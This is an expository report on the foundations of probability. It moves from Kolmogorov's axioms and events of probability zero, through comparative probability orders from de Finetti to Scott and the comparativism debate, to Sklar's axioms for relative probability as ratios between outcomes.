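# Probability as ratios: comparing outcomes in pairs, events of probability zero, and what Kolmogorov's absolute probabilities leave out

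## Kolmogorov's axioms and events of probability zero

Standard probability theory assigns each event a single number between 0 and 1, called an absolute probability because it doesn't refer to any other event. The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published axioms for this theory in 1933 in a German monograph, the *Grundbegriffe*, translated into English as *Foundations of the Theory of Probability* (1950). A smaller literature starts instead from comparisons between events, such as "twice as likely as" or "at least as likely as". The choice usually makes little difference, because two absolute probabilities can be compared by dividing one by the other, but it matters when both are zero, because their ratio is then undefined.

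### The axioms, with a die

The roll of a die has six possible outcomes, of which exactly one will occur. An event is a set of outcomes, so "even" is the set containing 2, 4 and 6. Orloff and Bloom (2014), in *Probability*, lecture notes for an MIT course, compute the probability of an event by adding up the probabilities of its outcomes. A fair die, with 1/6 on each face, therefore shows an even number with probability 3/6. Kolmogorov worked with events from the start. If E is the set of all outcomes, his first five axioms come to this:

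- Axioms I and II: E is an event, and combining events (by "and", "or" and "but not") always yields further events.
- Axiom III: every event A has a non-negative number P(A), its probability.
- Axiom IV: P(E) = 1. This is normalisation.
- Axiom V: if A and B have no outcome in common, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B). This is finite additivity, since repeated use of the rule covers any finite number of mutually exclusive events.

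The axioms imply that P(not A) = 1 − P(A), so the impossible event, the set with no outcomes in it, has probability zero. But an event can have probability zero without being impossible, and much of what comes later depends on this.

Infinite collections of events need a further rule, countable additivity. Under this rule, the probability that one of an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Suppose someone rolls a fair die until a six appears. The first six comes on roll n with probability (5/6)^(n−1) × 1/6, where n can be any positive whole number. The probability that it comes on an even-numbered roll is therefore 5/36 + 125/1296 + ..., which adds up to 5/11.

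Kolmogorov put the rule in another form, as Axiom VI, the axiom of continuity. Under this axiom, if each event in a sequence is contained in the one before and no outcome is common to them all, their probabilities must tend to zero. For example, the events "the first six comes after roll n" form such a sequence as n grows, because no whole number is larger than every n, and their probabilities, (5/6)^n, tend to zero. Given the first five axioms, Axiom VI is equivalent to countable additivity, and it holds automatically when there are only finitely many events.

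Kolmogorov wrote that it is almost impossible to explain what this axiom means in experience, because any process that people can actually observe yields only finitely many events, and infinite collections are idealised models. He restricted himself "arbitrarily" to models that satisfy the axiom because researchers had found the restriction expedient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* still describes the step from finite to countable additivity as controversial.

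### Odds and conditional probability

Odds are a ratio of two probabilities. On a fair die, the odds of an even number against a one are 1/2 to 1/6, or 3 to 1. Teaching material from the University of Dundee calls probability an absolute measure of uncertainty and odds a relative one. Two events have odds of 3 to 1 whether their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2 or 0.0003 and 0.0001. Sklar (2022), in *Relative Probability on Finite Outcome Spaces*, lets odds take any value from 0 to infinity, inclusive. On the die, an event of probability zero has odds of 0 against a one, and a one has infinite odds against that event.

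Conditional probability is also a ratio. The probability of A given B is

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B),

so a roll already known to be even is a six with probability (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3. Kolmogorov stated this ratio formula only for the case in which the event in the denominator has positive probability.

*The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (Shafer and Vovk, 2003) describes how mathematicians of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries looked directly to the world for the probability of A "after B has happened", then multiplied it by the probability of B to get the probability of both. Kolmogorov reversed this order. He started with the probabilities of all events, including joint ones, and defined the conditional probability of A given B as the probability of both divided by P(B). This ratio is undefined when P(B) is zero.

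### Probability zero without impossibility

The usual example of a possible event with probability zero is picking a particular point at random from the interval between 0 and 1, when the probability of landing in any stretch of the interval equals the length of that stretch. The point 1/2 lies inside a stretch of length 1/10, another of length 1/100, and so on. The probability of picking it cannot be larger than any of these lengths, so it must be zero. The same argument applies to every other point. Since some point must be picked, an event of probability zero always happens.

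This is consistent with countable additivity. The rule applies to infinite sequences of events, and no sequence contains all the points of an interval, so it does not imply that the whole interval has probability zero. The points could not all have tiny positive probabilities instead. At most ten points can have a probability of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can have 1/100 or more, and so on, which means all the points of positive probability can be listed in a single sequence. Nearly all the points in the interval must therefore have probability zero. The philosopher Alan Hájek takes this kind of case as evidence against the ratio formula as an account of what conditional probability is. In Hájek's *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, giving zero to genuine possibilities is one of four kinds of "trouble spot". The others are giving them infinitesimals (positive values smaller than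 every positive real number), vague values, or no value at all.

Many of Kolmogorov's predecessors connected probability zero to practice through what later writers called Cournot's principle, after the nineteenth-century mathematician Antoine-Augustin Cournot. According to its strong form, as stated in *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (Shafer and Vovk, 2006), an event of small or zero probability that someone singles out before a trial will not happen on that trial. Cournot's example was a heavy cone balancing on its tip, which he thought mathematically possible but physically impossible. The event must be singled out in advance because some point of the interval is bound to turn up, even though a person who names a point beforehand can be confident of not seeing it.

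### Kolmogorov's Remark II

In two pages of his 1933 book, Kolmogorov related his axioms to experience through two principles. By Principle A, if one repeats a trial a large number of times n and the event A occurs m times, it is practically certain that m/n will be close to P(A). Principle B is the strong form of Cournot's principle, which applies to a single trial.

The second of Kolmogorov's two closing remarks in the section concerns events of probability zero. He wrote that P(A) = 0 does not make A impossible. By Principle B, A is practically impossible on one particular trial, but it does not follow that A will never occur in a sufficiently long series of trials. Principle A implies only that m/n will be very small. Kolmogorov's example was that it might equal 1/n, meaning that the event occurs once.

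Most probabilists today would object to this, and *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (Vovk, 2026) examines whether it can be right. It cannot be right if the number of trials is some n chosen in advance, because the probability that A occurs at least once is no greater than the sum of its probabilities on the separate trials, which are all zero. This argument needs only the first five axioms and holds whether or not the trials are independent. With countable additivity, the same bound also covers an infinite series. But Vovk proves that Remark II is consistent for a series with no limit chosen in advance, in a theory without Axiom VI. There is a finitely additive probability under which A has probability zero on every trial but probability one of occurring on some trial.

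An appendix to the note shows what such a probability can look like. Suppose that A is sure to happen exactly once in an infinite series, and that the only uncertainty is when. Vovk sorts all sets of trial numbers into "big" and "small" ones, so that every finite set is small, any two small sets together make a small set, and a set is big exactly when its complement is small. The single occurrence of A then falls in a big set with probability one and in a small set with probability zero. Any trial named in advance is a small set by itself, and so are the first million trials. (The technical name for such a sorting is a free ultrafilter. Nobody can write one down explicitly, because its existence depends on the axiom of choice or something equally non-constructive.)

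In this model the trials are independent, and its predictions about any fixed number of trials match those of the model in which A never happens. But someone who repeats the trial until A occurs will, with probability one, stop after some finite number of trials n. The observed frequency of A is then exactly Kolmogorov's 1/n.

Comparing Vovk's model with the die shows how it conflicts with Axiom VI. For the die, the event "the first six comes after roll n" had probability (5/6)^n, which shrinks to zero as n grows. In Vovk's model, the matching event, "A happens at some point, but after trial n", has probability one for every n. Axiom VI forbids this because no possible series belongs to all these events.

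The inconsistency depends on assuming that Principle B applies to a whole series of trials considered as one large experiment. A reader who rejects this assumption can accept both Remark II and Axiom VI. Vovk finds the rejection hard to accept, because one could then not apply the theory to sequences of experiments. On a looser reading, a probability of zero is only approximately zero, and the error builds up over many trials. Émile Borel and other French probabilists of the period did not sharply distinguish zero from very small probabilities, but Vovk thinks such looseness is out of keeping with Kolmogorov's rigour. It is not known whether Kolmogorov had anything like the finitely additive model in mind. The remark appears in a chapter that precedes Axiom VI. The second Russian edition of 1974, which his student Albert Shiryaev updated, omits the words "by no means" and the example of 1/n.

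### Zero divided by zero

The problem with ratios can arise with only three outcomes, without a continuum or an endless series. Let a be the outcome that a thrown die comes to rest on a face, b that it stays balanced on an edge, and c that it stays balanced on a corner. A modeller who rounds the probabilities of the very unlikely outcomes b and c down to zero will write P(a) = 1 and P(b) = P(c) = 0, and these numbers satisfy all six axioms. Sklar uses the same assignment, for three unnamed outcomes, to show where absolute probabilities lose information.

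R(x, y) denotes how many times as likely x is as y. Comparing a with b is straightforward, since R(b, a) = 0/1 = 0 and R(a, b) is infinite. R(b, c) should be the number r for which P(b) = r × P(c), but both probabilities are 0, so every finite r satisfies the equation. The ratio is therefore undefined, which Sklar marks with a star: R(b, c) = *. The ratio formula for conditional probability also fails here, because the probability of an edge, given that the die has landed on an edge or a corner, is 0/0.

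One person may think an edge is twice as likely as a corner, and another may think the two are equally likely, yet both can write down the same three numbers. Comparing those numbers by size does not distinguish their views either, because the edge and the corner both have probability zero and so rank equally with each other and with the impossible event.

With finitely many outcomes, the modeller can give each one a positive probability instead of rounding some to zero, and then every ratio exists. This does not work for the random point in an interval discussed above. Another option is to leave such questions unanswered. Kolmogorov rejected conditioning on an isolated event of probability zero when he discussed a well-known puzzle about great circles on a sphere. In *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (2014), the philosopher Wayne Myrvold concludes that probabilities conditional on such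 events are for the most part "more trouble than they are worth". Anyone who wants an answer has to build the missing comparison into the theory from the start.

### Three other places to start

Kolmogorov chose events and their probabilities as the basic concepts for simplicity, and he noted that other systems, such as those of Richard von Mises and Sergei Bernstein, derive probability from other concepts. For the comparisons in this report, there are three main candidates for the basic concept.

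A theory can begin with judgements of the form "X is at least as likely as Y", which order events without assigning them numbers. In a survey chapter on such judgements, Konek names Koopman, Good, de Finetti, Savage and Joyce among those who have used them to explain what a numerical degree of belief is. For the die, the theory would include the statement that an edge is more likely than a corner, but would not specify by how much.

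Ratios between outcomes carry more information than absolute probabilities. Sklar, building on earlier work by Kohlberg and Reny and by Heinemann, takes the ratio R as basic and gives it its own axioms. One can then set R(b, c) = 2 and make R(a, b) and R(a, c) infinite, so that an edge (b) is twice as likely as a corner (c) and a face (a) is infinitely more likely than either.

The remaining candidate is conditional probability itself, taken as a basic function P(A | B) rather than defined by division. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Popper, Rényi, van Fraassen, Spohn, and Roeper and Leblanc among those who developed such systems. Here one would stipulate that the probability of an edge, given an edge or a corner, is 2/3. For two exclusive outcomes, this is equivalent to a ratio of 2 to 1. Ranking events by probability does not determine either figure without further assumptions.

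"Comparative probability" now usually means an ordering of events, and "relative probability" usually means a ratio, but older authors used "relative probability" in several senses. Shafer and Vovk found that Felix Hausdorff used it in 1901 for what is now called conditional probability. Borel used it in 1914 for P(E)/P(not E), the odds on a single event. In 1822, Sylvestre-François Lacroix used it for P(E)/(P(E) + P(F)), where E and F are incompatible events. For the edge and the corner of the die, this ratio would again be 0/0.

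## Ordering events by likelihood, from Keynes and de Finetti onward

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes argued that people can often rank probabilities they can't put numbers on. He thought of a probability as a logical relation between a conclusion and the evidence for it, and held that some pairs of probabilities can't even be ranked. When the barometer is high but the clouds are black, the probability of rain may be neither greater than, less than, nor equal to the probability of no rain. Regoli (1998), in *Comparative Probability Orderings*, counts Keynes among those who wanted a theory of probability that could stand without numbers. Bruno de Finetti, Bernard Koopman and Leonard Savage, the other main figures in this tradition, instead used comparisons to arrive at numbers.

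### De Finetti's axioms

Mackenzie (2019), in *A foundation for probabilistic beliefs with or without atoms*, traces the ordering approach to Sergei Bernstein's work of 1917, but most later authors build on axioms that de Finetti published in 1931. Let E again be the set of all outcomes and ∅ the impossible event. A ≿ B means that A is at least as likely as B. If B ≿ A holds as well, the two are equally likely, written A ~ B, and if it does not, A is more likely, written A ≻ B. The union A ∪ C is the event "A or C". As Konek, in *Comparative Probabilities*, states them, the axioms are:

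- Non-triviality: E ≻ ∅.
- Non-negativity: A ≿ ∅ for every event A.
- Transitivity: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C.
- Totality: for any two events, A ≿ B or B ≿ A.
- Additivity: if C has no outcome in common with A or with B, then A ≿ B if and only if A ∪ C ≿ B ∪ C.

According to Regoli, de Finetti's original version was stricter and required every possible event to be more likely than the impossible event ∅, a condition now called regularity. The weaker axiom allows a die's landing on its edge to be exactly as likely as ∅, which de Finetti's version rules out.

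Additivity means that adding the same outcomes to both sides of a comparison never changes the result. Someone who thinks a six is more likely than a five must also think "a six or a one" is more likely than "a five or a one". Every order that comes from a numerical probability has this property, because adding the same probability to both sides of an inequality doesn't change its direction.

People do not always judge this way. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, yet would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If people bet on the event they think likelier when the prizes are the same, then these people reverse their ranking of red and black when yellow is added to both. Daniel Ellsberg described such choices in 1961. As Mackenzie notes, researchers usually attribute these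 choices to a dislike of unknown chances, so the choices may show more about how people bet than about what they believe.

Keynes would have objected to totality instead. In an example of Konek's, a car is behind one of three doors, a, b or c. You think door a is more likely than b and door b more likely than c, and you have no further opinions. Any probabilities that respect those two judgements will make "a or c" more likely than "b or c", so you seem committed to that as well. But some of them make "b or c" more likely than a, and others do not, so you can consistently have no view on that question. Later authors worked out when an incomplete order like this matches the comparisons on which all the probability functions in some set agree. Without totality, you can therefore still use numbers, but not a single number for each event.

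### A coin beside a hundred-sided die

"Heads is likelier than tails" is compatible with any value of R(heads, tails) above 1, and if the coin is all there is to compare, the order contains nothing more. But suppose you can also compare heads with events on a fair hundred-sided die, such as "the die shows 60 or less". If heads is more likely than 60 or less, but less likely than 61 or less, then its probability lies between 0.60 and 0.61. Tails lies between 0.39 and 0.40, and the ratio of heads to tails is between 1.50 and 1.57. You can find this range without judging any number, by judging the faces of the die equally likely and placing heads among the events they form. A die with a thousand sides would narrow the range further.

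To get numerical probabilities from the order, de Finetti also assumed that one can divide E into n equally likely events, however large n is. According to Regoli, de Finetti proved that under this assumption exactly one probability function fits the order.

Koopman, an American mathematician, also relied on divisions into equally likely parts in his papers of 1940, but he compared conditional events. His basic statement had the form "A given B is at least as likely as C given D". An ordinary comparison of A with C is the special case where both conditions are E, the event that is certain to happen. We can learn much more about rare events from conditional comparisons. A thrown die may be far less likely to land on an edge or a corner than a hundred-sided die is to land on any one face, and we then learn almost nothing about the ratio of edge to corner by comparing each directly with those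 faces. But if a corner, given an edge or a corner, is as likely as a five or a six on an ordinary fair die, its conditional probability is 1/3 and an edge is twice as likely as a corner. The usual numerical version of such comparisons, which Konek sets out, covers only conditions that are more likely than ∅.

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage divided E into small parts instead of equal ones. He assumed that whenever A ≻ B, one can divide E into finitely many events so unlikely that B together with any one of them is still less likely than A. Coin tosses make this plausible, because any particular sequence of heads and tails becomes very unlikely after enough tosses, even if the coin is somewhat biased. From this and his other axioms, Savage derived a unique probability function. The assumption can hold only if there are infinitely many outcomes, and many decision theorists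 treat it as a convenience rather than a requirement of rationality.

Savage defined "A is at least as likely as B" through preference. It means that a person who will get the better of two prizes if an event happens, and the worse if it doesn't, never prefers that the event be B rather than A. Koopman instead took the comparisons as given by intuition. This difference matters little to the mathematics, but the disagreement about ratios at the end of this section depends on it.

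### An order that no numbers fit

De Finetti conjectured that his five axioms were enough even without equal parts, so that every such order on finitely many outcomes would match some probability function. This is true for up to four outcomes. Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg showed in 1959 that it fails for five. Their counterexample contains four comparisons. Conder and Slinko (2004), in *A Counterexample to Fishburn's Conjecture on Finite Linear Qualitative Probability*, give it with the outcomes numbered differently; with a suitable renumbering, it looks like this:

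| Less likely event | More likely event | Weight of each event (see below) |
|---|---|---|
| {4} | {1, 3} | 7 |
| {2, 3} | {1, 4} | 9 |
| {1, 5} | {3, 4} | 12 |
| {1, 3, 4} | {2, 5} | 14 |

Suppose that some probabilities p₁ to p₅ fitted all four rows. The probabilities of the events in the left column would add up to 2p₁ + p₂ + 2p₃ + 2p₄ + p₅, because outcomes 1, 3 and 4 appear twice and outcomes 2 and 5 once. The right column would have the same sum. But every event on the right is supposed to be more probable than its neighbour on the left, which would make the right-hand sum larger, so no probabilities can fit all four rows.

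The contradiction arises only if at least one comparison is strict. Delgrande, Renne and Sack (2019), in *The Logic of Qualitative Probability*, state the example with "no more probable than" throughout, and that wording alone would allow all four comparisons to be ties.

The ties also show most easily how an order can contain these four comparisons and still satisfy de Finetti's conditions. If outcomes 1 to 5 have the weights 2, 4, 5, 7 and 10, both events in each row weigh the same, as the last column shows, and no other pair of disjoint events ties. The order follows these weights except where there are ties. It breaks the four ties in favour of the event on the right, and it breaks any tie that comes from adding the same outcomes to both sides in the same direction. This order is additive by construction. It could fail to be transitive only if three of the broken ties cancelled one another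 out, and here no fewer than all four cancel. Conder and Slinko prove a general theorem about building orders in this way.

The resulting order is close to a numerical one, since it never ranks a lighter event above a heavier one. According to Regoli, Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg's second example, with six outcomes, is worse, because no probability function fits its order even if the function is allowed to turn strict comparisons into ties.

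Comparative probability orders also appear in voting theory. Conder and Slinko describe a result by Vladimir Danilov about voting rules in which each voter sorts the options into two classes. Every such rule that satisfies Kenneth Arrow's condition of independence of irrelevant alternatives corresponds to a comparative probability order on the set of voters. The rule is weighted majority voting exactly when some probability function fits that order, with each voter's probability as their weight. An order that no probability function fits still gives a usable voting rule.

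### Scott's condition

In 1964 the logician Dana Scott gave a condition that excludes all such cases when the number of outcomes is finite. It applies to any two lists of events, A₁, ..., Aₙ and B₁, ..., Bₙ, such that whichever outcome occurs, the same number of events happen in each list. The condition requires that if Aᵢ ≿ Bᵢ for every i, then Aᵢ ~ Bᵢ for every i. So if one event in the first list is more likely than its counterpart in the second, some other event in the first list must be less likely than its counterpart.

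The left and right columns of the table are two lists of this kind. If outcome 1 occurs, two events in each column happen, and if outcome 2 occurs, one event in each column happens. Since every event on the right is strictly more likely than its counterpart on the left, the order violates the condition.

By Scott's theorem, a total order on the events of a finite E matches some probability function exactly when it satisfies non-triviality, non-negativity and this condition. De Finetti's other two axioms, additivity and transitivity, follow from the condition. For additivity, the lists A, B ∪ C and B, A ∪ C each contain A, B and C once, so they always contain equally many true statements. The condition then implies that if A ≿ B, B ∪ C cannot be strictly more likely than A ∪ C. Transitivity follows in the same way from the lists A, B, C and B, C, A.

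Regoli reads the condition as a rule about bets. Suppose you hold four tickets, one for each event in the left column, and each pays £1 if its event happens. Because you think each event on the right is more likely than its neighbour on the left, you would pay a small fee to swap each ticket for one on the neighbouring event. After four swaps, your new tickets pay the same total as the old ones would have, whatever the outcome, and you have lost the fees.

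Bets also show why the condition is sufficient. Konek turns each judgement A ≿ B into a gamble that pays 1 if A happens and loses 1 if B happens. A probability function that fits the order must give each such gamble an expected value of zero or more, and a gamble in favour of the strictly less likely event a negative one. Each gamble is a point in a space with one coordinate for each outcome. The acceptable gambles and their combinations fill a cone, and the averages of the unacceptable ones fill another convex region. Scott's condition holds exactly when the two regions do not meet. A flat surface then separates them, and the coefficients in its equation, rescaled to add up to 1, are the probabilities.

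Checking the condition can take a lot of work, because the lists may be long. The economist Peter Fishburn conjectured that for n ≥ 5 outcomes, it is enough to check for violations involving at most n − 1 distinct comparisons. Conder and Slinko confirmed this for six outcomes and refuted it for seven. They gave the seven outcomes weights of 27, 25, 24, 22, 19, 15 and 11, then broke seven ties to obtain an order that passes every test involving up to six comparisons but fails one involving seven.

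The condition is also much less obvious than de Finetti's axioms. Delgrande and colleagues object that in earlier logical systems it required infinitely many axiom schemes of rapidly growing size. They propose comparing lists of events instead. A basic statement is then that the likelihoods of A and B add up to no more than those of C and D, even when A and B overlap. This requires only a finite set of fairly simple axioms. But the axioms are simple because addition is built into the basic relation, and a person who can tell which of two events is likelier may have no ready opinion about which of two sums is larger.

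### Infinitely many outcomes

When there are infinitely many events, Scott's condition guarantees only that some assignment of probabilities matches the order on each finite collection of them. There may be no single real-valued function that matches the order on all of them, because the order may contain infinitely small differences. Countable additivity is a further requirement, and its counterpart for orders is monotone continuity, which Villegas introduced in 1964: if the events B₁, B₂, ... are each contained in the one before, and each is at least as likely as A, then the event that all of them happen is at least as likely as A.

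Mackenzie quotes Arrow, who described this assumption as "the harmless simplification almost inevitable in the formalization of any real-life problem". The assumption corresponds to Kolmogorov's Axiom VI and excludes Vovk's finitely additive model for the same reason.

Monotone continuity alone does not guarantee that numerical probabilities can match the ordering, because the example with five outcomes satisfies it trivially. Villegas also required that there be no atoms. An atom is an event more likely than ∅, each part of which is as likely as either the whole event or ∅. A point picked at random from an interval involves no atoms, because any stretch splits into two shorter ones. Monotone continuity, the absence of atoms and de Finetti's axioms together yield exactly one countably additive probability function.

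Many ordinary problems do have atoms, however. If someone rolls a die until a six appears, each possible number of rolls is one. Mackenzie gives two weaker conditions, either of which will do in place of Villegas's ban when combined with monotone continuity:

- Unlikely atoms: some event that contains no atoms is at least as likely as its complement. Tomorrow's rainfall could be an example, if a dry day is no likelier than a wet one and the possible amounts on a wet day vary continuously. "No rain" is then the only atom.
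- Third-order atom-swarming: for each atom there is a sequence of mutually exclusive events, all less likely than the atom, which one can sort into three groups, each at least as likely as the atom when taken together.

The rolls of the die satisfy the second condition, because the first six is five times as likely to come after roll n as on it. The first six is less likely to come on any particular later roll than on roll n, and the later rolls together provide enough for three groups. Tossing a fair coin until it shows heads fails the condition, because the first head is only as likely to come after toss n as on it. The coin's outcomes still have numerical probabilities. Mackenzie's conditions avoid Scott's long lists and pick out two large classes of orders for which unique numbers exist, but they therefore don't cover every order that some numbers fit.

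### One order, several ratios

An order may also fit too many probability functions. For the thrown die, suppose a face is more likely than an edge and a corner combined, and an edge is more likely than a corner. Any positive probabilities fit this order if the probability of a face is greater than 1/2 and an edge is more probable than a corner, so R(edge, corner) can be 1.01 or a million. The order also doesn't distinguish a face that is ten times as likely as an edge from one that is infinitely more likely, since both give the same ranking of the eight events.

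Ties in the order determine the numerical probabilities. Regoli gives a criterion of Fishburn's for n outcomes that all have positive probability. The probabilities that fit the order are unique if and only if the order contains n − 1 ties between events with no outcomes in common, whose equations are independent of one another. A coin by itself has two outcomes and needs one tie, so its order settles the ratio of heads to tails only if the coin is fair.

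Ties can also determine unequal ratios. Suppose that outcomes 2, 3 and 4 are equally likely, and that outcome 1 is exactly as likely as "2 or 3". The probabilities must then be 2/5, 1/5, 1/5 and 1/5. Outcome 1 is twice as likely as outcome 2 because it is as likely as "2 or 3", and outcomes 2 and 3 are equally likely. Elliott (2024), in *The Measurement of Subjective Probability*, compares this with length, where one rod is twice as long as another if it matches two copies of the shorter rod laid end to end.

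### Do ratios of confidence need preferences?

Philosophers disagree about whether this fully explains what it means to be twice as confident of one thing as of another. Stefánsson (2016), in *What Is 'Real' in Probabilism?*, defends the view that comparative beliefs are primitive and psychologically real, while numerical degrees of belief are not. This kind of view is called comparativism. An obvious difficulty for it is that replacing every probability p with 9p + 1 doesn't change the order. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 then become 6.4 and 3.7, and the first is no longer twice the second.

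The comparativist can answer that the order also relates an event to its parts, and that the new numbers misrepresent this relation because they no longer add up for mutually exclusive events. If someone judges A to be as likely as the union of two mutually exclusive events, each as likely as B, then they are twice as confident of A as of B, whatever scale is chosen. An order that satisfies Savage's assumption always contains enough equally likely parts for such comparisons.

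In *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence*, Elliott accepts that the explanation works whenever the order fits only one probability function, but argues that ratios can be meaningful in other cases too. The argument uses three probability functions on three outcomes:

| Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | R(2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 | 2 |
| 4/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 3 |
| 5/10 | 4/10 | 1/10 | 4 |

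All three rank the events in the same way. Outcome 1 ties with "2 or 3", but that is the only tie between events with no outcomes in common, and Fishburn's criterion requires two. People who hold these probabilities and maximise expected utility (the average value of an option's consequences, weighted by their probabilities) will therefore choose differently. The first person is indifferent between one unit of utility if outcome 2 occurs and two units if outcome 3 occurs. The second needs three units on outcome 3 to match one on outcome 2, and the third needs four. These exchange rates are the ratios in the last column, and the order of the events does not determine them.

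Koopman's conditional comparisons distinguish the first function from the other two, but not the second from the third. Given "2 or 3", outcome 2 is exactly as likely as outcome 3 in the first row, where both have probability 1/3, and more likely in the other rows. The second and third functions agree on every conditional comparison as well, so these comparisons don't determine whether outcome 2 is three or four times as likely as outcome 3.

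A comparativist can reply that three outcomes are too few to describe anybody's beliefs. If we add the hundred-sided die to the example, someone with the second set of probabilities will rank outcome 3 above "the die shows 11 or less", while someone with the third set will rank it below. On this view, the two people already differed in their comparisons, but the small example omitted the ones on which they differed.

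Elliott anticipates this move in the draft, arguing that the comparativist has to show that everyone whose ratios are meaningful does have beliefs about such further events, not just that somebody could make finer comparisons. Those beliefs must also contain the right ties. The comparativist should also have some reason to assume the extra structure besides the wish to save comparativism, since the exchange rates already explain the ratios. Elliott compares confidence with density. Putting two equal lumps of lead together does not produce anything twice as dense as lead, so the method of copies fails, and ratios of density get their meaning from the relation of density to mass and volume. Confidence might similarly get its ratios from its role in decisions, without being reducible to preference.

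Konek describes a case used by Savage's critics, in which two people in a state of nirvana are indifferent between every prospect and the way things are, but still disagree about which events are more likely. These people have no exchange rates, so if one of them can think rain twice as likely as snow, the meaning of that thought must come from something other than preference. The case counts against treating preferences as the general source of ratios, but it does not refute Elliott, who claims only that preferences provide the best explanation in some cases. The exchange rates also depend on the rule that connects belief with choice, and Elliott acknowledges James Joyce's argument that a slightly different formulation of expected utility would make only ratios of differences meaningful.

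Another objection concerns people who break the axioms. In *Comparativism and the Measurement of Belief*, Elliott asks how a system of comparisons can give meaning to degrees of belief when the believer is irrational in ordinary ways. Any order that fits a probability function ranks A at least as high as B whenever B logically implies A, and nobody notices all such implications. Yet it seems to make sense to say that someone who misses some of them is much more confident of one claim than of another. Elliott's book offers comparativists a partial remedy. It applies additivity only to events that the person treats as incompatible, rather than to all events that really are, and shows that the comparisons still determine ratios under suitable conditions.

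If a thrown die has probability zero of landing on its edge and probability zero of landing on its corner, both outcomes are less likely than any single face of any fair die, however many sides it has, so comparison with a die cannot measure them. Bets cannot measure them either, because a person who maximises expected utility is indifferent to any finite prize on either outcome, so prizes on the two have no exchange rate. An order can still rank the edge above the corner. Coletti and Regoli, developing an idea of de Finetti's, found axioms under which such orders match a primitive conditional probability, with A ranked at least as likely as B (A ≿ B) exactly when P(A | A ∪ B) ≥ P(B | A ∪ B).

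## Defining probability by ratios on a finite set of outcomes

A ranking can show that the die is more likely to land on an edge than on a corner, but usually not how much more likely. Sklar's 2022 paper (revised in 2023) starts from the ratios themselves, using a function R applied to pairs of outcomes from a finite set. Outcomes have no individual probabilities at the start, and nothing has to add up to 1. Absolute probabilities can be calculated later if the ratios contain enough information.

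### Arithmetic with zero, infinity and *

R(a, b) can be any number from 0 upwards, infinity, or the undefined value *. A ratio of 0 means that a is infinitely less likely than b, and an infinite ratio means the reverse. Since the axioms involve multiplying and inverting ratios, the unusual values need rules:

- 1/0 = ∞, 1/∞ = 0 and 1/* = *.
- Infinity times a positive number, or times infinity, is infinity.
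- 0 × ∞ = *.
- * times anything is *.

Zero times infinity is undefined because the product could be anything. Suppose a is a thousandth as likely as b. If b is a thousand times as likely as c, then a and c are equally likely, but if b is a million times as likely as c, then a is a thousand times as likely as c. Rounding the small ratio to 0 and the large one to infinity makes these cases indistinguishable. For the same reason, 0 × * is not 0, since the undefined factor might have been infinite.

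### Identity, inverse and composition

A relative probability function is a function R that satisfies three axioms for all outcomes a, b and c:

- Identity: R(a, a) = 1.
- Inverse: R(a, b) = 1/R(b, a).
- Composition: R(a, c) matches R(a, b) × R(b, c).

A value x matches a value y if x = y or if y = *, so matching is not symmetric. The composition axiom therefore requires R(a, c) to equal the product unless the product is *, in which case R(a, c) can be anything, including *.

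None of the axioms is redundant. The inverse axiom allows the ratio of an outcome to itself to be either 1 or *, the only values that equal their own inverses. The identity axiom requires it to be 1, which rules out a function that is * everywhere but satisfies the inverse and composition axioms. Identity also makes an outcome of probability zero exactly as likely as itself, although dividing its probability by itself would give 0/0.

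Without the inverse axiom, R(a, b) could be 2 while R(b, a) is *, so a would be twice as likely as b but the reverse comparison would be undetermined. Composition allows this because it requires R(a, a) to match R(a, b) × R(b, a), and here that product is 2 × * = *, which every value matches.

Composition keeps separate comparisons consistent. Suppose someone holds that R(a, b) = 2, R(b, c) = 3 and R(a, c) = 5, and will exchange betting tickets at these rates, each ticket paying £1 if its outcome occurs. A trader can give this person one ticket on a for two on b, exchange those for six on c, and buy back the ticket on a for five of the six. The trader now has the original ticket and a free ticket on c. If R(a, c) were 6, as composition requires, the trader would only break even.

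The axiom involves at most three outcomes at a time, but longer chains need no further rule. If R(a, b) × R(b, c) × R(c, d) has a value, applying composition twice shows that R(a, d) equals it. Orders of events were harder to check because Scott's condition had to cover lists of any length.

### Why equality would be too strong

It might seem simpler to require that R(a, c) equal the product. The ratios already suggested for the thrown die, with an edge twice as likely as a corner and a face infinitely more likely than either, show why this fails:

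| R(row, column) | Face | Edge | Corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 1 | ∞ | ∞ |
| Edge | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Corner | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

Comparing the edge with the corner through the face gives 0 × ∞ = *. If composition required equality, R(edge, corner) would also have to be *, and the theory could not express the comparison it was meant to add.

Requiring equality would also contradict the identity axiom. Going from the edge to the face and back gives 0 × ∞ again, so R(edge, edge) would have to be * rather than 1. The same contradiction would arise wherever a ratio was 0, infinite or undefined. Only functions whose ratios are all positive and finite would satisfy the axioms, and these contain exactly the same information as absolute probabilities.

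A relation that worked in both directions would be too weak. If * also matched every number, someone could accept that a is twice as likely as b and b is three times as likely as c, but decline to compare a with c. The one-way relation rules this out, because R(a, c) must equal 2 × 3 = 6.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Sklar names Alfréd Rényi, Heinemann, and the economists Elon Kohlberg and Philip Reny as forerunners. Rényi started from conditional probabilities. In *Independence on relative probability spaces and consistent assessments in game trees* (1997), Kohlberg and Reny use relative probabilities to compare any two events, even events of probability zero. They focus mainly on how to define independence in this setting.

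Sklar cites works by Heinemann from 1995 and 1997 on relative probability measures. This is probably the economist Frank Heinemann, who completed a doctorate at the University of Mannheim in 1995, according to his entry in RePEc, a database of economics research.

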